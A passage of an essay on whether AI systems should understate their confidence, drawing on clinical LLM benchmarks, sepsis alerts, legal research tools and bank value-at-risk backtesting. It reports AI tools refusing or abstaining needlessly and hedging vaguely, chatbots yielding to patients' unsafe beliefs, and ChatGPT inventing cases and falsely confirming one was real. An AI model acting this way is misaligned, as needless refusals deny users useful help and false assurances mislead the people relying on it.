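Some wrong answers do far more harm than others, so a confidence score is most useful if it is low on the dangerous ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models for this using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could cause serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. The researchers asked each model every question repeatedly and used the consistency of its answers as the measure of confidence. This differs from a stated probability, because a model can be consistently wrong.

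Without any reference material, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly and chose a high-risk option 12.0% of the time. Their confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk ones, and it was at least 80% in two thirds of the high-risk errors. A clinic that withheld every answer with confidence below 80% would therefore still show eight of the 12 high-risk errors the models made per hundred questions.

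If the clinic subtracted ten points from every score and kept its bar at 80%, it would withhold every answer that used to score below 90%. That would remove more high-risk errors, but also more correct answers. If confidence were unrelated to danger, halving the 12 high-risk errors would mean withholding half the answers, including about 37 correct ones. The scores in this study identified dangerous answers somewhat better than chance, but subtracting ten points from every score doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

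Better evidence had a much larger effect. When the models also saw a clinician's short explanation, they answered 94.1% of the questions correctly and chose a high-risk option only 2.6% of the time. The clinicians knew the correct answers when writing, so this is the most that good evidence could achieve. Adding one distracting sentence raised high-risk errors to 3.5%, and the models' confidence in those errors rose from 85.4% to 88.3%.

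Searching for evidence automatically was less successful. A system that searched a radiology reference site in several steps was slightly more accurate than one that searched only once (78.1% against 76.0%), but high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. A confidence threshold that was safe enough for the single-search system might therefore not be safe enough for the multi-step one.

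High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. Without reference material, the 15 worst of the 200 questions had high-risk error rates between 53% and 97% and produced more than a third of all high-risk errors. A designer who could recognize such questions in advance would gain more by sending them to a radiologist than by lowering confidence on all 200.

Verbal confidence ratings can be even less informative. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. Changing every "high" to "medium" would put the same warning on those 23 responses and about 1,570 others.

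### How health benchmarks score hedging

Developers use benchmarks to improve their models, so how a benchmark scores doubt can affect how cautious a chatbot becomes. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by physicians for scoring the replies. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) quotes some of these criteria. A reply about nausea and vomiting gains seven points for asking about details such as fever, medicines and pregnancy, and loses six for recommending an emergency call without first checking for warning signs. Another criterion gives eight points for telling the patient to call emergency services or go to hospital immediately. Another gives five points for expressing doubt about the right thing, neither too strongly nor too weakly.

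HealthBench penalizes both missing and needless caution, but its points don't measure harm. If a model earned eight points for a justified emergency referral and lost six for a needless one, with no other criteria, it would score highest by recommending emergency care only when the chance of an emergency was at least 43%. Applying that threshold to chest pain would be reckless.

*IMCBench* (2026), which tests conversations about medical images, doesn't penalize a model for sending someone with a harmless condition to a doctor, as long as the recommended urgency is reasonable. A model could do well on that part of the test by referring everyone. *MIRA* (2026) rates avoiding the question and repeating disclaimers on separate scales, and defines "heavy hedging" as disclaimers at the start, middle and end of a reply.

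A general disclaimer also scores low for honesty about doubt in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). A bare "please consult a doctor" scores two out of five, and a reply that names the source of the doubt, such as the lack of a chest X-ray, scores three. To score five, a reply must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and suggest a next step where one would help.

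A vague answer that sounds cautious can even do harm, because a patient who already wants to delay care can take it as permission. In *MedPRESS* (2026), simulated patients pressed chatbots to accept an unsafe belief, such as that they could delay care. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the patient 34.7% of the time and gave an ambiguous answer 36.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini agreed 21.9% of the time and gave an ambiguous answer 3.5% of the time.

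### What sepsis alerts did to hospitals

Hospitals have long used software that leans towards caution. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so sepsis alarms go off even when the illness is fairly unlikely. In 2018 Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

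The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found that alerts across four hospital groups rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but staff still had to deal with them.

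*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found that it performed poorly. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would have a 50% chance. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the researchers estimated that clinicians following the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. Epic had reported better results, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers called that definition imprecise in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

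Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which was much better but still often raised false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis before they met the criteria for it. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

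False alarms can outnumber correct ones even with a fairly accurate model, because sepsis is rare. At one of the sites, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model correctly raised no alarm for 96% of the others. Of 10,000 such patients, 180 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them, along with about 390 patients who didn't have it. The same arithmetic applies when a chatbot hedges its reassurance about a common symptom that rarely has a dangerous cause.

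Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alarms for each correct alert when it counted every prediction separately, and judged that this "would likely be unsustainable in routine clinical care".

Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore correct alerts too. Suppose a hospital lowers its alert threshold so that the model flags 80% of sepsis cases instead of 60%. If the extra false alarms lead staff to act on only two alerts in three, they will catch 53% of cases, down from the 60% they caught when they acted on every alert. This example is hypothetical, and the two studies of alert numbers didn't measure how often clinicians overlooked a correct alert. But Hua and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians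 override medication warnings at high rates, and Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts shows that caution can lead to patients getting no warnings at all.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

Clinicians seem to want different things from an AI depending on why it is unsure. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about an AI that prescribes medicines and passes doubtful cases to them. In a scenario where more knowledge wouldn't remove the doubt, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. In a scenario where the doubt came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. A lower confidence percentage alone wouldn't tell a clinician which kind of doubt the AI had.

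Explanations also matter to health professionals. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 British professionals said they would trust a recommendation more if the AI explained it, especially when the suggestion was unfamiliar, and 16 said the tool had to be simple to use. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, specialists who run heart-lung machines during operations preferred an explanation laid out as a decision tree to a chart of probabilities. Both groups were small, and what they said they preferred may not lead them to the best decisions.

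Patients also want to be told about uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends that prediction models show how uncertain each estimate is, partly because patient groups asked for this. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people who read fictional consultations preferred doctors to say more about their uncertainty, even though this could be slightly more worrying.

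For the reassured patient with stomach pain, a chatbot could state the 5% risk without raising or lowering it, and ask whether the pain has moved to the lower right side. It could also explain that pain moving there would make appendicitis more likely, and that the patient should go to hospital if that happens.

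## Does stated doubt help in legal work, where sources can be checked?

A confidence figure adds little to legal advice that a lawyer can check against sources, because checking takes little effort and professional rules require it anyway. It matters more for predictions, such as how a judge will rule, which nobody can check in time. People without a lawyer may be unable to check either kind of advice, so it is harder to say whether a confidence figure helps them.

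### What a lawyer can and can't look up

| Claim | How to check it | What an accurate confidence figure adds |
|---|---|---|
| "This case exists" | Search a court database, which takes minutes | Almost nothing |
| "This case supports your argument" | Read the judgment and see whether a later court overruled it | Shows which cases to read most carefully |
| "The court will rule for you" | Wait for the ruling | Helps the client decide whether to settle |

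Suppose looking up a case takes a lawyer five minutes, worth $25, and citing an invented one leads to a $2,500 fine. Skipping the search makes sense only if the chance that the case is invented is below 1%. Harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would lower that limit further. The lawyer should therefore search whether the AI reports 90% confidence or lowers that to 80%.

Finding out whether a real case supports an argument takes longer, and lawyers often get it wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), the database listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A confidence figure for each citation could save time by showing the lawyer which ones are weakest, but lowering every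 figure by the same amount wouldn't change which ones those are.

Predictions are different. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that a legal question can be so new or unsettled that no document answers it. Suppose a claimant will receive £100,000 if she wins and pay £20,000 in costs if she loses, and the defendant offers £40,000 to settle. If her chance of winning is 60%, going to court is worth £52,000 on average, and she should refuse the offer unless she is willing to give up £12,000 for certainty. If an AI understates her chance as 45%, going to court appears to be worth only £34,000, and she accepts.

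The same lowered figure that makes the other side too timid would make the defendant too bold. Paying up to £52,000 to avoid the trial would be worthwhile, but a defendant who believed the 45% figure would offer no more than £34,000. The accuracy of such predictions is also hard to check, because a case that settles never gets a ruling.

### What a reticent research tool gained and lost

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial research tools that search a legal database and then write an answer from the documents they find. Their makers had advertised this method as a way to avoid hallucinations, and one promised "hallucination-free" citations. Between March and May 2024, the researchers asked each tool 202 questions and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as false if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it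 as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | False | False, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the others. Ask Practical Law AI was by far the least likely to give a complete answer. It gave about half as many false answers as the Westlaw tool, but also fewer than half as many accurate ones. It gave 45 fewer accurate answers per hundred questions than Lexis+ AI, and no fewer false ones. Almost half of its complete answers were false.

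If a lawyer acted on every complete answer, the reticent tool would be better than the Westlaw tool once a false answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an accurate one did good. But at that point both tools would do more harm than good. Lexis+ AI would be the best of the three however harmful false answers were.

The likely reason is that Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, while the other two also searched cases and statutes. It often declined to answer because it had no relevant article, which is different from detecting that an answer would be wrong. The study therefore compares whole products, so it doesn't show what would happen if one product became more cautious. Answer length also matters, because a longer answer has more room for a mistake, and the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words while Ask Practical Law AI's averaged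 175.

An apparent safeguard in Westlaw's tool may have made errors harder to find. The tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. Those citations would have alerted lawyers to the claims most likely to be wrong, and leaving them out made those claims the hardest to check.

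### What later tests found

These results are for products from early 2024, and both companies have since released newer ones. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One case doesn't show how often the newer tools are wrong.

The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put about 200 research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers, and lawyers and librarians marked the responses without knowing who had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also counted source quality and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without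 AI got 69%.

None of the four held back as much as Ask Practical Law AI. Of the four, Midpage failed most often to give a normal answer. It gave no response to three questions because of technical faults, and for eight it reported that it couldn't find the right documents. ChatGPT also reported missing documents eight times, but it often answered from memory anyway, which earned it some marks. "I couldn't find the judgment, but I believe the rule is this" can be more useful to a lawyer than a refusal, because the lawyer then knows what to look for.

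The two studies aren't directly comparable. Vals AI gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean 20% of the answers were false. It also let companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing.

Demir's test from October 2026 deals more directly with caution. Models read 5,314 passages from American judgments, each citing a case, and chose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the cited case stood for. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 of them, so the right choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, which gives a probability for each option, had the lowest rate of any model, at 30%.

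But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was available, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models. It picked more wrong holdings than Gemini in those passages too. Over the whole test, the published rates imply that Jev made only about 30 fewer wrong citations than Gemini but about 800 more needless abstentions, or roughly 25 needless searches for each wrong citation avoided.

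Comparing two models' answers worked much better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, or only about one more for each wrong citation avoided. Disagreement between the models helped identify wrong answers.

Demir tested mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, and an authority can be missing in other ways, such as when a later court has overruled it. Automated checking is also less reliable on realistic documents. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its published scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It also took an average of 15 steps per excerpt.

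### How courts treat a tool's confidence

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York judge P. Kevin Castel penalized two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. Castel still found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, because he had good reason to think that some of the cases didn't exist and avoided finding out.

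A tool's assurance was therefore no defence. *Mata* doesn't decide how much a tool's warning would count against a lawyer, but the reasoning suggests that it could count. A lawyer who filed a citation the software had marked as doubtful could hardly claim to have had no reason to check it.

The English High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases involving nonexistent authorities. It warned that chatbots can make confident assertions that are untrue, and it held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators.

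The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to read every contract it summarizes. The tool's measured accuracy can therefore affect how much checking is required. A deliberately lowered figure would be useless for this purpose, because the lawyer needs to know how often the tool is right.

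Lawyers have a stricter duty for citations in court documents, and it applies whether or not they used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted citing two nonexistent cases but denied using AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the Nebraska Supreme Court didn't determine where the cases came from, but removed them, referred the lawyer for possible discipline and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations either way.

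By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the total large. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, and the database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem.

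### Why the duty to check weakens the case for understating confidence

A lawyer who obeys these rules will look up every citation before filing it. Understated confidence can't make those citations safer, but it can do harm earlier, when the lawyer is deciding which arguments to pursue. If the AI suggests a sound but unusual argument and reports 50% confidence when 70% would be accurate, the lawyer may drop it without reading the cases, leaving the client without an argument that might have won.

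Such losses are hard to see because courts publish decisions about invented cases but rarely mention good arguments that nobody made. Like the advisers described earlier, companies that sell legal AI are therefore blamed only for errors, which gives them a reason to hedge too much. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should decide how cautious a tool should be, since the harm from a wrong citation depends on the user, the matter and the court.

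Many lawyers don't check their sources, even though they could. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. A lower stated confidence might prompt some of these lawyers to check. But in the photo experiment described earlier, understating confidence by ten points barely changed how often participants accepted the advisers' wrong answers, and lawyers who ignore court orders may also ignore a confidence figure.

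Software can address this more directly because it can look up citations. Hicks describes free tools for comparing AI output with real court records. For mistakes that a search can't catch, a tool can mark the sentences that need attention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this approach to summaries of witness testimony, flagging omissions and unsupported claims for a person to check. A note that a sentence has no support on the pages it cites shows a lawyer what to check, unlike a rating such as "70% confident".

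### People without a lawyer

Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Courts tend to be more lenient with them than with lawyers. In about two weeks of Charlotin's entries from April and May 2026, nine of 18 lawyers had to pay a penalty or costs, but none of the 28 people representing themselves did. They can still lose because of a bad citation. In one of those cases, an Iowa appeals court refused to consider a litigant's arguments because she hadn't supported them with valid authority.

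The argument from professional duty depends on somebody competent checking the advice, and here there may be nobody. A tenant may be able to confirm that a case exists, but not whether it applies to an eviction in another state. Liu and colleagues note that people who can't afford commercial legal databases have a harder time checking citations. Users without legal training may also leave out important facts or misunderstand the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept the mistake and build on it. The Stanford results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and GPT-4 often corrected false assumptions in the questions.

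So there is a stronger case for protecting these users from overconfident advice, and American regulators have acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". But these users also have more to lose by ignoring good advice. Suppose a tenant facing eviction gains one unit by acting on right advice, loses four by acting on wrong advice, and loses two by doing nothing and missing the deadline. By the earlier formula, the tenant should act on any answer that is at least 40% likely to be right. If doing nothing were harmless, the threshold would be 80%.

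Advice that is 70% likely to be right leaves the tenant 0.5 units worse off on average, but doing nothing leaves them two units worse off, so the advice is worth following. A tenant who is put off by a lowered figure or a vague warning loses the 1.5-unit difference. A lawyer with the same answer could check it before acting, and would lose little by doubting it.

Telling the tenant to consult a lawyer helps only if the tenant can find one. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models and found that they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, though they did better at explaining the law, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. The name of a free legal clinic and the deadline for replying to the landlord would help the tenant more than lowering the stated confidence by ten points.

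## What has finance learned from rewarding cautious risk estimates?

Since the 1990s, regulators have penalized banks whose trading losses exceed their own risk estimates too often, but not banks whose estimates are too high. Many large banks overstated their risk in the calm years before the financial crisis that began in 2007. That extra caution disappeared during the crisis because their models adapted slowly to turbulent markets.

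### Value at risk and its backtest

Banks usually estimate risk with value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. In an example from the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a bank with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level should lose more than that about once every 100 trading days. The bank is in effect 99% confident that it won't lose more than $100 million tomorrow. If such losses are much rarer than that, its VaR is too high, which means its confidence is too low.

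VaR also affects how much capital (shareholder funding that can absorb losses) a bank must have. Regulators originally set the capital charge for trading by multiplying VaR by at least three. The exact multiplier depends on a backtest, which counts the days when the bank lost more than its VaR over 250 trading days, or about a year. The table shows the original multipliers, from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and those in the current international standard, *Internal models approach*. Both documents come from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators.

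| Excess losses in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase in capital charge | Chance of this result if the VaR is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% |
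| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

The Basel Committee now bases the charge on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, though the backtest still uses VaR. The current multipliers are much lower, but they apply to this different measure, and the percentage penalties have hardly changed.

A year of results is too short to reliably separate good models from bad ones. A bank with an accurate VaR has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, while a bank whose VaR covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in it. The original rules therefore let a bank in the yellow zone argue that its model was sound, but made the red-zone penalty almost automatic.

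The current standard also tests each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 excess losses in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. A desk with an accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6 a year, respectively.

Each country decides how to adopt the standard. American regulators were still preparing their final version on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) summarizes their March 2026 proposal, under which banks would use a standard formula by default and need permission to use their own models.

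### Does the penalty really reward caution?

The backtest penalizes banks only for understating VaR, since a bank with no excess losses gets the same multiplier as a bank with four. But overstating VaR still raises a bank's capital charge, which is the multiplier times the VaR.

Suppose a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and its accurate VaR is $100 million. Under the original rules, its multiplier would average 3.05, allowing for the times bad luck raised it, and its charge would be $305 million. If the bank reported $88 million, which would cover about 98% of days, its multiplier would average 3.32 and its charge would be $292 million. If it reported $200 million, it would almost never leave the green zone, but its charge would be $600 million.

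In terms of capital, then, the rule slightly rewards understating risk and heavily penalizes overstating it, so banks must have other reasons for caution. The bank that reported $88 million would have a 56% chance of leaving the green zone in any year, and regulators can investigate a bank with too many excess losses or stop it from using its own model.

Banks that are short of capital have more to gain from a low VaR. In *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that a bank's losses exceeded its VaR more often after its own capital fell, which suggests that some banks understated their risk to save capital. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a bank can easily understate its risk on purpose without breaking the rules.

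The 15 large banks in Begley and colleagues' data averaged 0.62 excess losses per quarter between 2002 and 2012, almost exactly the 0.63 expected from 63 trading days at the 99% level. But studies of individual banks show large errors in both directions that this average hides.

### Two excess losses in 7,354 days

Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined the six largest Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the banks' Value-at-Risk estimates about 74 times, but they did so only twice, a gap too large to be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their Value-at-Risk by 19% to 79%, depending on the bank.

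Neither the banks nor their regulator would supply the data, so the researchers wrote software to read the daily figures from graphs in the banks' annual reports. Two of them had described this method in a student project, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006). Small reading errors are likely but can't account for the result. Bank of Montreal could have cut its VaR by 80% and still had only ten losses larger than its VaR in 1,268 days, when about 13 would have been normal.

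Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of those days, which suggests that steady income may have offset some of its trading losses. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks backtested VaR against profits that included fees and commissions, although VaR covers only changes in the value of the bank's holdings. If a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $12 million on its holdings but earns $3 million in fees, it reports a loss of $9 million and no excess loss. A VaR can therefore look cautious when it is too low. The Basel Committee now requires banks to leave fees and commissions out of the test.

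Perignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to how banks combined risks. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $10 million, and their results are unrelated and follow bell curves. They will rarely have a terrible day together, so their combined VaR is about $14 million. A bank that adds the two figures together would report $20 million. However, *Diversification and Value-at-Risk* (2010) later found no sign that American banks systematically made this mistake.

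Wang and Deng suggest other motives for a bank's managers to overstate risk. Investors and clients may take a loss above the VaR as a sign of danger, and banks may fear that the regulator will punish them even though the rules allow some excess losses. The managers would then be like the advisers discussed earlier, who hedge because clients blame them only for errors. Wang and Deng didn't test these explanations.

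Better estimates were available. A simple statistical model estimated VaR using only each bank's past daily profits and losses. Losses exceeded its estimates an acceptable number of times at all six banks, even though its VaR was much lower than the bank's own at four of them.

A later student dissertation, *Value at Risk Disclosures* (Alkhub, 2011), found instead that Royal Bank of Canada and Bank of Montreal did not overstate their VaR from 2001 to 2010. The dissertation is unpublished, and its longer period includes the financial crisis, so it doesn't show that the earlier figures were wrong for the calm years.

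### How the caution disappeared in the crisis

The best evidence on the crisis comes from confidential daily records that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the years before June 2007 with the crisis that followed. In the earlier years, the banks' VaRs were about twice as high as they needed to be, and losses almost never exceeded them.

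During the crisis, three of the banks had excess losses on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% means 25 excess losses a year, and the red zone starts at ten. The average VaR at the two worst banks was less than a third of the amount needed to cover losses on 99% of days.

Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks had excess losses at a rate not significantly different from 1%. A regulator who looked only at this average would have thought them well calibrated, although they had been far too cautious in calm markets and far too confident in the crisis.

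The banks' models adapted too slowly. They estimated possible losses from one to five years of past market movements, so the earlier quiet years still outweighed months of turbulence. O'Brien and Szerszen compared them with a GARCH model, which raises its estimate soon after large gains or losses. Before the crisis, the GARCH model's VaR was lower than the banks', and losses exceeded it on 0.9% of days, close to the intended 1%. During the crisis, losses exceeded it too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' VaRs, and the days on which they did so weren't clustered.

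O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the study beyond the crisis in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* and found that the banks' VaRs were too conservative again.

A fixed deduction from an AI's confidence could fail in the same way. It may look cautious on familiar questions but be far too small on unfamiliar ones, as the networking and exam results described earlier showed.

### What the overstatement cost and whom it protected

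In the earlier example, doubling an accurate VaR of $100 million adds $295 million to the bank's capital charge. Shareholders have to provide that money, and customers may also be worse off if the bank raises its prices or trades less. Wang and Deng point out that overstating VaR is costly for banks, but they do not estimate the cost.

The extra capital protects depositors and other creditors, as well as taxpayers, who might otherwise have to rescue the bank. It also spares managers from explaining excess losses. But the capital charge depended on estimates that rose slowly, so it offered less protection in the crisis than the earlier overstatement of risk suggested.

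A bank that overstates its risk bears much of the cost itself, which gives it some reason to stop. But an AI developer may lose very little by understating its model's confidence, because the harm falls on users who ignore correct advice.

The Basel rules contain a second layer of caution. Regulators ask each bank for a loss that it should exceed on 1% of days, then apply a publicly known multiplier to that figure. They can change this margin of safety without making the bank's estimate less accurate. This resembles the approach described earlier of pairing an honest probability with a strict threshold for acting. If a bank also inflates its VaR, it accounts for the same need for caution twice.

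O'Brien and Szerszen found that before the crisis, even inflated VaRs tended to be higher before days with larger gains or losses. People who knew about the overstatement could therefore still use VaR to tell riskier days from safer ones, just as users can still rank an AI's answers after a uniform deduction from its stated confidence. At the two banks that did worst in the crisis, this relationship disappeared.

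### What American regulators said about conservatism

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on models. They accepted that a bank unsure of a model's accuracy could prudently adjust it to give more severe results. But they warned that the effect of such adjustments on a complex model may not be obvious, and that an assumption that starts out conservative may not stay so.

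SR 11-7 gave the example of a bank that picks an extreme point from a model's range of possible outcomes. This isn't cautious if the model got the range wrong, which is roughly what happened to VaR in the crisis. The guidance therefore asked banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and to tell the people using the model about it. It also warned that conservatism could discourage a bank from improving a model, and that too much of it could lead people to discount the results.

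These warnings also apply to an AI that understates its confidence. A developer that followed them would publish the size of the deduction and evidence of its effect, and keep working on the model's accuracy. But users who know the size of a uniform deduction can undo it, as the first sections explained.

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which has no passage on conservatism. Banks may still adjust a model's output with overlays, and may recalibrate or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected. The regulators put more weight on comparing a model's output with actual outcomes and investigating persistent deviations. A VaR that losses almost never exceed would be one such deviation, so this approach could expose excessive caution as well as excessive confidence.

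The new guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which includes language models, because they consider the technology new and changing fast. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

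The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old rules fit language models poorly but objects to removing them without a replacement. It predicts that bank examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its AI. For now, a bank that wants to lower the confidence its chatbot states to customers has no specific US guidance on how to justify doing so.

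### When a language model answers financial questions

Tests of financial advice are most useful when they count wrong answers and refusals separately. In *FinanceBench* (2023), Islam, Kannappan and colleagues asked several language models 150 questions about public companies and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo, searching a collection of company documents, answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time.

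For an investor, that combined figure could mean a gain or a large loss. Suppose the investor acts on every answer, gaining one unit from each right answer and losing nine from each wrong one. The investor would gain 19 units if all 81 failures in a hundred were refusals, but lose 710 if they were all wrong answers.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, but the distinction still matters because current models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, as the factual recall results described earlier showed.

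Securities supervisors have so far applied investment firms' general duties to AI. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded firms in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and it listed accuracy among the concerns about such tools. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms in May 2024 that they must act in their clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and it warned against over-reliance on AI by staff and clients. Neither asked firms to make an AI sound less certain. A firm that understated its confidence in a suitable investment might find it harder to show that it served the client well.

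### Why AI advice is harder to backtest

A bank learns each day whether its loss exceeded its VaR, but an investor who follows an AI's recommendation may wait years for the result. Even then, it may be hard to tell from the result whether the advice was good, since luck can make a sensible investment lose money or a reckless one pay off.

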